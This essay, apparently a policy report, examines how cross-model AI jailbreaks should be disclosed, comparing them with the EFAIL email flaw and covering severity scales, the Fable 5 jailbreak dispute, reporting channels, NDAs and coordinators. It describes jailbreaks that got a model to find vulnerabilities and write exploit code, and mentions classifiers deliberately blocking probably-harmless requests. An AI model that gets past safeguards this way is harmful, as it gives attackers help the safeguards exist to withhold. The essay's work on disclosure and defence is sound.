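But S/MIME was a written standard with a working group that could add an integrity check, publish the new text, and expect developers to implement it. The similarities in how AI models are trained come from common habits, published methods and overlapping data. Nobody maintains these as a standard, so there is no corrected version for developers to adopt. The Frontier Model Forum lets large developers exchange information, but it does not write a specification that their models must follow.

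Attack results also vary too much between AI models for a shared standard to explain them well. The EFAIL attacks worked on 23 of the 25 programs that supported S/MIME, but in the prompt-injection competition, the same set of attacks worked 2.5% of the time on one model and 53% on another. Each developer's work on its own model clearly made a large difference.

AI developers have one advantage over email developers, which is that their fixes don't need to be compatible with each other's products. A new S/MIME encryption method helps only if both the sender's and the recipient's programs support it, so email developers had to wait for each other. If a workable defence against a class of jailbreaks exists, Anthropic can change Claude's training or classifiers without waiting for Google to change Gemini.

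A cross-model jailbreak is therefore more like direct exfiltration than like the flaw in the S/MIME standard, because the developers of each email program could mostly fix direct exfiltration separately. CERT/CC's concern about fast and slow vendors also applies, since one developer might fix the jailbreak in a week and describe it publicly while another was still working on a fix.

The biggest risk is that some affected developers never hear about the jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. Well-meaning researchers can also leave developers uninformed. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and only the British and American government AI institutes received all the attacks. Another company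 would therefore not automatically see the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, although these were especially likely to work on its own models. EFAIL's researchers had caused a similar problem by redacting other products from the copies they sent to vendors.

### Shared safeguards

Products with different base models can share a safeguard. For example, HubSpot's Breeze uses PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta, as a protective layer around OpenAI's models. If someone found a way past such a tool, other products that relied on it could be exposed, whichever model they used. The developers of those models might not notice the problem, because the failure would be in software they had not written.

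The safeguard's maker is the right party to fix this. If it runs the safeguard as a hosted service, one change reaches every deployer. If deployers have downloaded the safeguard, each must install the new version, and some will not know they need to. The situation with mail gateways in EFAIL was similar, because changing the email program could not fully make up for what the gateway had done.

A jailbreak that gets past the safeguard can still fail because the base model refuses, so a finder can misjudge which part is at fault. If the jailbreak works on only two of five products that use the same safeguard, the safeguard may still have failed in all five, with better-trained models refusing in the other three. If it works on products with different base models, the cause may be a safeguard from the same supplier rather than a flaw the models share.

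### A worked example

Suppose a developer offers a model through a paid interface and also publishes its weights. A travel agency uses the paid interface for a booking assistant. A tutoring company has downloaded the weights, trained them further on school exercises, and runs the resulting homework helper on its own servers. A researcher finds a class of jailbreaks that makes the booking assistant give dangerous instructions.

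The researcher reports the jailbreak to the travel agency, which seems natural because the agency's name is on the product. The agency can look up the exact model and version and limit the assistant to travel questions for now, but it can't repair the model. Unless the agency forwards the report to the model's developer, the weakness will remain in every other product that uses the same model.

The developer does hear about it, confirms that the jailbreak works on the model outside the booking assistant, and adds a classifier to its hosted service. The classifier protects the travel agency without the agency having to do anything. It doesn't protect the tutoring company, whose copy of the same model never contacts the developer's servers.

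The developer could help the tutoring company by retraining the model and publishing new weights. The company would then have to find out about the new weights, repeat its own training and test the homework helper again. It could act sooner by adding its own classifier, but only if somebody told it about the problem. The developer has no list of the people who downloaded the model, so it may have to make a public announcement, which attackers can also read. A short private notice to known deployers would help only those who had registered with the developer.

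Now suppose the researcher had found the jailbreak in the homework helper. The tutoring company would need the report first, because its extra training might have weakened the model's refusals. Before deciding whom to tell, the researcher should test the jailbreak on the original model. If it failed there, the developer would have little to fix, but if it worked, the developer and the travel agency would also need to know.

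In both versions, the developer and the tutoring company can each fix something the other can't. The travel agency can reduce the danger in its own product and supply details, but it depends on the developer for the real fix.

### What the reporter has to specify

If a report names only the model, people may look for the flaw in the wrong layer. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the model's version, how the finder accessed it, and the finder's location, which can affect what laws apply. Most of the reporting systems the researchers examined collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

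An attack's success can depend heavily on the model's version. In the prompt-injection competition, attacks succeeded almost three times as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Gemini 3 Pro, so a report that named only "Gemini" would be nearly useless. Settings also matter, though they made less difference for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which failed 30% of the time when set to reason before answering and 35% otherwise. Koch criticized EFAIL's test results on similar grounds.

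How the finder reached the model shows which safeguards the jailbreak got past. A developer's own chatbot, its paid interface and a downloaded copy of the model may have different classifiers or none. The surrounding product's instructions, tools and filters can also create a weakness or hide one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises safety testers for concentrating on models and neglecting the larger systems in which people use them. A finder who tests only one product can wrongly blame the model for a weakness that the product created.

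Sometimes the finder can't supply these details because the product chooses its model automatically, as Breeze does, or doesn't reveal which one it uses. The finder should then name the product, give the date and time of the test, and ask the deployer to identify the model. The report should also list the other models and products on which the finder tried the jailbreak, including those where it failed, and the number of attempts on each. A single failure is weak evidence that a jailbreak doesn't work on a model, since some of the attacks in the competition failed when repeated on models where they had originally worked.

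Testing every model that a jailbreak might affect is a lot of work for one person, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to obtain harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. CNAS instead wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on models from across the industry.

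## Rating how serious the flaw is

Once a finder knows which products a flaw affects, someone has to rate how serious it is. The rating influences how many people hear about the flaw early, how long vendors get to fix it, and occasionally whether a product stays on the market. Well-informed people disagreed widely about the seriousness of both EFAIL and the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, partly because they were rating different things.

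### The argument over EFAIL

Matthew Green wrote on Cryptography Engineering that EFAIL was "about as bad as things get" for a cryptographic flaw. He thought it even worse that experts had known about most of the underlying weaknesses for years. Green was most worried about S/MIME, which he thought was probably the most widely used email encryption in companies.

Werner Koch used the phrase "pretty overblown" for a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had advised people to disable their encryption plug-ins, though he is often cited as playing down the flaw itself. His main argument was that OpenPGP had an integrity check, the MDC, and S/MIME did not. He conceded that S/MIME had no short-term fix except giving up HTML email. A day later, he assumed that 99.9% of the messages GnuPG created were safe because the recipient's GnuPG could reject them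 if an attacker removed the MDC. This figure was a guess, and it didn't account for plug-ins that displayed the text anyway.

Robert Hansen, who worked on both GnuPG and Enigmail, joined Koch's mailing-list thread to argue that the attack depended completely on email programs mishandling GnuPG's warnings. He thought the title of the researchers' paper, which described the work as breaking both standards, was greatly overstated. A week later, in *A postmortem on Efail*, Hansen (2018) was more forgiving. He expected people who develop new attacks to overstate the attacks' importance, because they are too close to the problem to judge its effect on users.

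Koch (2018), in *efail is imho only a html rendering bug*, quoted Hansen as saying that EFAIL included "very real attacks against S/MIME". But Koch doubted that S/MIME could leak text without serious bugs in the software around it.

Both sides could also point out that an attacker first needed a copy of the encrypted email. That rules out most casual criminals, and for an ordinary software flaw it would be a good reason to lower the rating. It is a weaker reason here because people encrypt email to protect it from someone who might get a copy, for example by intercepting it or breaking into a mail server.

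S/MIME did much worse than OpenPGP. The researchers could extract text from 23 of the 35 S/MIME programs they tested but only 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs, and the gadget attack on OpenPGP succeeded in about one attempt in three. OpenPGP's result is still poor for software that protects secrets, since an attacker with ten stolen messages could expect to read about three.

Green was therefore right about S/MIME, and Koch and Hansen were right that OpenPGP users were in less danger. No single rating for "EFAIL" could have been accurate for both standards. Whoever coordinates a disclosure should rate each flaw separately, even if the finder gave the flaws one name.

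### What the software scale would have said

The usual scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, scores from 7.0 are high, and scores from 9.0 are critical. The current version uses a lookup table, but version 3.1 has a formula that is easier to follow. For a flaw whose effects stay within one product, it is:

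`Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]`

`Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI`

`Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place`

`C`, `I` and `A` measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. `AV` is the attacker's route, `AC` is the difficulty of the attack, `PR` is the access the attacker needs beforehand, and `UI` is whether the victim must do something.

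EFAIL exposed text without altering or destroying the victim's data, so `C` is 0.56 and the other two losses are zero, giving an impact of 3.60. The attacker works over a network (0.85) and needs no account (0.85), but the victim has to open an email (0.62). The attacker also has to obtain the encrypted email. If a rater treats that as a serious difficulty (0.44), exploitability is 1.62 and the score is 5.3. If the rater does not (0.77), exploitability is 2.84 and the score is 6.5.

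Both scores are medium, which seems too low for the S/MIME attacks. CVSS treats the loss of secrecy as one kind of harm among three, but secrecy is the main reason people encrypt email. The formula also has no term for the number of products affected, so a flaw in 23 programs gets the same score as a flaw in one.

### Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing the same abilities, which helps to explain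 why a report of a jailbreak caused such alarm.

Researchers at Amazon made the report. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* mentions a reported call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to the administration. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

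On 12 June the department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safeguard classifier, under what CyberScoop described as an agreement with the Commerce Department. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

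The government gave little public explanation for its decision. CNAS quotes the administration as saying the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked on the problem. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release. On this account, the controls were a precaution and did not reflect a considered rating of how serious the jailbreak was.

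There is a case for precaution when a credible source reports that the safeguards on a very capable hacking tool have failed. But the jailbreak doesn't explain why the controls also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Axios reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, wondered whether the administration was acting on objective security concerns, given its open hostility to Anthropic.

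Anthropic initially complained that it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report, it concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit.

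Anthropic also said its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that the Amazon jailbreak fell within this margin. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Most outside experts who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, co-author of the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, to read the Amazon report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that tested the repairs. She considered this ordinary defensive work and argued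 that trying to block it would make the model less useful to defenders. She said in an Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter opposing the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders signed.

This is good evidence that what the Amazon researchers obtained was not very dangerous. It's weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak might have unlocked, because known and planted flaws are a fairly easy test. Someone would also have to try the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Most of the public detail came from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic had approached, although Stamos had also talked to technical staff involved in the dispute.

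Anthropic's comparison with other models showed that weaker ones could produce the same output, but Anthropic did not report whether they needed Amazon's technique to do so. They may not have, because a model that performs a task when asked normally has no refusal to get past. The comparison makes the Fable 5 jailbreak less serious, but it is not evidence of a cross-model jailbreak or a reason to notify OpenAI or Moonshot of a flaw in their safeguards.

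### Two scales for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted longer because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. CNAS proposed one on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Anthropic outlined another when the controls ended, then published a fuller draft after the model returned. It was working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

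Anthropic calls its scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores four things and adds up the results:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. Output that greatly speeds up the work of experts gets the top score, 4.
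- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the total gives a minimum level, which the rater may raise. Reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, or a single output that is dangerous enough on its own. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4. Getting a model to repeat an attack from common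 tutorials would be CJS-0.

CNAS wants the government to assess a jailbreak's *universality* (how many requests and fields it covers), *depth*, *unlocks* (how dangerous the unlocked content is) and *diffusion* (how many people can obtain or reproduce it). Depth is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation, or a long task by an AI agent. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents within days. The agent version would be considerably more worrying, since breaking into a network takes many steps. Anthropic's scale does not rate depth separately, though depth might affect the rating for capability gain or breadth.

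| Question | CVSS | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harmful is the result? | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of misuse does it allow? | No separate measure | Breadth | Universality |
| How hard is it to use? | Difficulty, access needed, victim's actions | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion |
| Does it last through long tasks? | No | No separate measure | Depth |
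| Who can get the method? | Optional adjustment for known exploits | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How many vendors are affected? | No | No | No |
| What is the result? | Score from 0 to 10 | Level from 0 to 4 | Four judgements, with no formula |

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, so someone who finds a jailbreak for biological weapons can't use it as written. CNAS's proposal covers any field, but it has no scoring rules, so two people could easily reach different conclusions about the same jailbreak.

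A CJS level can change over time even if the jailbreak doesn't, whereas a CVSS base score is supposed to stay fixed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbroken model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner detects it.

Discoverability can change even faster. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0, and one that is already public gets the full score. An embargo therefore lowers the rating, and a leak like the one that ended EFAIL's embargo would immediately raise it. A developer that sets priorities by the current rating could postpone work on a jailbreak that would become urgent if it leaked. It would be safer to rate a jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if the method were public.

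### The missing count of vendors

Neither proposal rates how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. "Breadth" and "universality" both refer to the range of things an attacker can do, and "diffusion" refers to the number of people who can use the method. CNAS wants the government to test reported jailbreaks on models from across the industry, but as a step in handling reports, not as a factor in the rating.

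The number of affected models arguably doesn't matter much for severity, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, which calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". If one very capable model is already open to attack, four more vulnerable models may not increase the harm by much.

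The response, however, depends heavily on how many companies' models the jailbreak works on. If it works on only one, that company can fix it or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did, but if it also works on four other companies' models, the same action sends attackers to those.

CJS could even underrate a cross-model jailbreak. Anthropic measures capability gain against tools already widely available, including other AI models. Suppose a technique makes five leading models give the same dangerous help, which all five would otherwise refuse. If each developer counts the other four jailbroken models as available tools, each can conclude that its own model adds nothing, and all five may rate the jailbreak CJS-0. The draft does not rule this out. To avoid it, raters should compare the jailbroken model with other models that have not been jailbroken.

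The simplest remedy is to report the count beside the severity level instead of adding it to the score. A report could give the CJS level for each model, followed by how many developers' models the finder tested and how many failed. A coordinator could then see how urgent the jailbreak is and how many companies to notify.

### Rating the Amazon report

Published facts are enough for a rough CJS rating of the Amazon jailbreak.

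| Criterion | Published facts | Rough rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight reproduced the exploit | Zero |
| Breadth | It worked on several vulnerabilities but produced only one exploit | Above zero, probably low |
| Ease of weaponization | Researchers needed several manual steps | Fairly low |
| Discoverability | Confidential at first, then partly described in the press | Zero at first, then much higher |

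Because the first row shows no capability gain, scoring stops at CJS-0 and the other rows don't count. That would make the jailbreak informational, an awkward rating for one that took two models off the market for more than two weeks.

A different judgement on capability gain would change the result. Anthropic reported that weaker models could do the same work, but not whether they did it as quickly or as reliably. A rater might also consider what the technique could do with harder targets than the report's examples. If it helped Fable 5 find serious flaws that other models miss, the capability gain could be high, and the other three criteria would then affect the rating. The government presumably feared this, although no public evidence shows that it happened.

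If the capability gain is above zero, discoverability is the next most important judgement. Moussouris thought the requests were ordinary. If that is right, a rater could reasonably give the jailbreak a high discoverability score even while the Amazon report was confidential, because Anthropic's draft treats a technique that is very easy to find as if it were already public.

Her argument that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour is harder to fit into the scale. She meant it as a reason to leave the model alone, but the draft lists the lack of a near-term remedy as a reason to raise a jailbreak's level, which makes sense only if the behaviour is dangerous.

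### Who does the rating

Anthropic wrote the draft after a dispute over its own product, and the rule that a zero for capability gain ends the scoring happens to favour Anthropic's side. The rule is reasonable, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should not be an emergency. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that AI companies have an incentive to play down jailbreaks, and Hansen's remark about people who develop new attacks suggests that finders are biased towards overstating them. Both should publish the evidence behind each score so that others can check it. CNAS would give the assessment to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reduce both biases, though Warner's doubts about the Fable 5 controls show that people may not trust the government's motives either.

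Anthropic says it intends to match its response to the severity level and to start deploying preliminary defences against the worst jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their rating. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any other company, including those helping to draft the CJS scale, had adopted it. In November the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria, so the industry may be moving towards a common scale. For now, a finder who reports a jailbreak to several developers can't assume that they will rate it the same way.

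## Choosing where to report and who coordinates

A finder whose jailbreak works on several companies' models can write to each company, ask a coordinator to do it, or do both. EFAIL's researchers wrote to vendors themselves and, in December 2017, also informed Germany's computer emergency response team (CERT) and its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). According to the EFAIL website, these bodies passed the information on to other CERTs and to companies.

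This mainly gave the warning more reach, which the researchers needed. They admit on their website that, with so many products to report, they failed to contact at least one S/MIME vendor. But the German bodies seem to have relayed the report without taking charge of it. The researchers still sent vendors copies of the paper themselves, and nobody was responsible for noticing that Werner Koch had closed GnuPG's issue in December and forgotten about it. A coordinator with a list of every vendor and its last reply would probably have followed up with him.

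### What the developers accept

There are few enough leading AI developers that a finder could write to all of them, but most have no channel meant for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or had no such programme. The table combines these findings with information from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pages, and uses NDA for non-disclosure agreement.

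| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Telling others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No NDA; other vendors allowed; publication after agreeing on timing |
| Anthropic's private weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Jailbreaks for weapons such as biological ones | NDA; consent needed even after a fix |
| Anthropic's public form and email addresses | Anyone | Universal biological jailbreaks (form); any jailbreak (email) | No clear terms |
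| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Accepted applicants | Universal biological jailbreaks | NDA |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Public programme | Jailbreaks only in exceptional cases | Ask first |
| Google's in-product feedback | Any user | Individual answers, not methods | No clear terms |
| SpaceXAI's safety address | Anyone | "Model issues" | No clear terms |

Anthropic has the most channels, and they are easy to confuse. Its general bug bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code. The May 2026 version excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them, while Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a different one. Longpre and colleagues note that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced AI researchers have trouble knowing where to send a report.

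In November 2025, Anthropic had a public form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. In Anthropic's case, then, Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak for biological or similar weapons. But on that page Anthropic didn't promise a reply or credit, or explain when the finder could tell anyone else.

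The open cyber programme came out of the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic announced it on the day the export controls ended, and said it was also creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock. The programme doesn't pay, but its terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, are the best available for a cross-model jailbreak because a finder can report the same technique to other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, made Anthropic more open about cyberattacks than about weapons. The timing supports this, although a company might also have good reason to be more careful with instructions for a pathogen than with an ordinary software exploit.

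OpenAI's main channel for reporting dangerous jailbreaks is private. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. The channel began as a temporary contest about GPT-5.5, which asked for a single prompt that would get answers to five biological questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the contest into a continuing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

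OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, the company may still consider a flaw that gives a direct path to user harm, provided that it also has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that only makes the model rude doesn't qualify, and a serious one that nobody knows how to fix may not either.

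Google relies on feedback tools in its products because it considers disclosure programmes a poor fit for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or complain that it is illegal, but can't describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI does provide an address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

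Personal contacts at AI developers are of limited help. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and has contacts at others, but developers still dispute its severity ratings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

### What a finder gives up by signing

An NDA with one company mostly determines when the finder of a jailbreak can publish, but if the jailbreak also affects other companies, the NDA may also determine whether they find out about it.

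The terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under NDA. Anthropic's private programme, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside it without express consent, "even resolved ones". Neither restriction ends when the developer fixes the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may tell a second affected vendor, and they read most such NDAs as also prohibiting disclosure to governments.

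The order in which a finder contacts vendors can determine which of them get a warning. Suppose someone finds a biological jailbreak that works on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, and applies to OpenAI first because it pays $50,000. After signing OpenAI's NDA, the finder may need a lawyer to work out whether sending the same prompt to Anthropic would break it. If the finder had written to Anthropic and Google before signing, both companies would at least have the report, though the NDA might still prevent the finder from discussing it further with them.

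Anthropic's general bug bounty handles this somewhat better. Researchers may not reveal even the existence of a flaw to a third party without Anthropic's written permission, but they may report similar flaws in other organisations' services. These rules seem to let a finder tell OpenAI that its model has a weakness, but not that Claude has it too. Each vendor would then be unaware of the wider pattern, as EFAIL's vendors were when they received redacted papers. The policy also lets Anthropic share a report with third parties to fix the problem, so a finder could ask Anthropic to warn the other vendors. However, the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether any of this applies to them.

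An older Anthropic policy, which closed in May 2026, was more helpful on this point. Under it, Anthropic asked anyone who found a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation (Anthropic, 2026). The current bug bounty policy does not include this request.

The companies do have reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says it wants to coordinate the timing of disclosure to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing before a fix could help attackers. Some material also stays dangerous after the fix, because an old prompt may still work on another company's model and an answer about a weapon doesn't become harmless. That is a good reason to keep prompts and answers secret indefinitely, but not to hide that a jailbreak existed or to withhold the method from another company whose model is still vulnerable. Barton-Cooper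 and Gleave propose NDAs that would keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge the developer's severity rating. The company that receives a jailbreak normally decides how serious it is, often using criteria the finder can't see, and a finder under NDA can't ask an outsider to check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report complaints that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest had no recourse if the company rejected their submission. They want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the decision in published statistics. Anthropic's draft CJS scale partly addresses the problem, at least for cyber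 jailbreaks, because outsiders can apply it themselves.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that developers may ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. Their evidence is indirect: a warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's support, which it later walked back, for a bill limiting developers' liability. Having too few staff to handle reports would explain the lack of replies just as well.

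### Legal protection for the finder

Testing a jailbreak usually means asking for things that the developer's usage policy forbids. Software companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. Anthropic's bug bounty policy includes one for researchers who act in good faith, obey the law, go no further than necessary to prove the flaw, and report it without threats or demands for payment. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has met these conditions.

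A policy that excludes jailbreaks may not protect the people who look for them. Each company can promise only that it won't take action itself, so someone who tries a jailbreak on five developers' models needs five safe harbours, and may have none. Longpre and colleagues call such protection essential, and mention that American copyright law has limited exemptions for security research. Those exemptions don't override a developer's usage policy.

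Cyber jailbreaks carry an additional risk because the finder may want to check whether the model's attack works. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally. It contains no special protection for researchers, who should test such output only on their own machines or with the owner's permission.

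If a jailbreak makes a model produce sexual images of children, the finder may commit a crime by keeping the evidence or sending it to the developer, whatever the motive. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned people about this.

### One form for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Eight of the 12 had some process for coordinating with other organisations and nine allowed public disclosure, but only three accepted anonymous reports.

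Only three of the eight places in the survey are plausible for reporting an unpublished cross-model jailbreak: CERT/CC, the research organisation MITRE, and 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI systems. The programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI exclude most jailbreaks, and Anthropic has since closed the one in the survey. The reporting framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, doesn't yet have a public form, and the form from the American cyber agency CISA is for security incidents. Of the three plausible places, only CERT/CC accepted anonymous reports. MITRE's system had no route to public disclosure.

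Reporting to several places also means filling in several forms. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields and MITRE's had 53, and the reporting systems classified flaws differently. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a finder could write one report and send it to everyone concerned.

The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form blocks the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. For example, someone reporting a jailbreak would normally be asked about attackers, while someone reporting an accidental failure would not. Only six fields are required, but a finder can fill in up to 30.

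The software then turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests where to send it. If the finder has named a model, the software suggests its developer. It may also suggest a coordinator such as CERT/CC, depending on the type of flaw. The finder chooses the recipients, and FLARE-AI delivers the report by email or directly into their systems. It can also convert the report into the format a recipient uses. Finders can instead download the file and send it themselves.

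By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its servers. This is sensible because a central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be an obvious target for attackers.

FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't coordinate the response. A finder can state a publication plan and request an embargo, but someone still has to get the vendors to agree on a date and chase those who don't reply. The form also makes it easy to tell too many people, since the recipients it suggests can include public incident databases. Longpre and colleagues intend those databases to receive only public information while developers get the full details. A finder under an embargo should still leave the databases off the list until the publication date.

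OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. So far, the published evidence that it works comes from trial sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. This evidence doesn't show whether vendors fix problems faster.

### Who could coordinate

Several bodies could manage a cross-model case or have proposed to do so. They differ most in whom they can reach and whether they can decide when the public finds out.

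| Coordinator | Coverage | Independence | Power over dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Any vendor, including deployers | Independent of the developers | Can publish without a vendor's consent, but can't force a fix |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | An association of the developers | None over the finder |
| New independent clearinghouse | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | Separate from developers, but they would fund its rewards | Would run a limited embargo |
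| CAISI and the National Security Agency | Models from across the industry | Independent of developers, but not of the administration | Would authorise publication |
| Clearinghouse in the executive order | Software flaws, with no mention of jailbreaks | Led by government, with voluntary industry participation | None stated |

CERT/CC is the strongest existing candidate. It accepts reports about any vendor's products, has decades of experience with reluctant vendors, and published notices about two cross-model jailbreaks in 2025. Two of its staff co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper. Its expertise is in software, so it may not be able to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and according to its own guide, the usual procedure may not suit every flaw in AI. But it can get a report to five developers on the same day without understanding biology, and it could ask outside specialists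 to check the answers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest for their proposed clearinghouse. Disputes over severity would still be harder for CERT/CC to resolve than for a body with its own experts.

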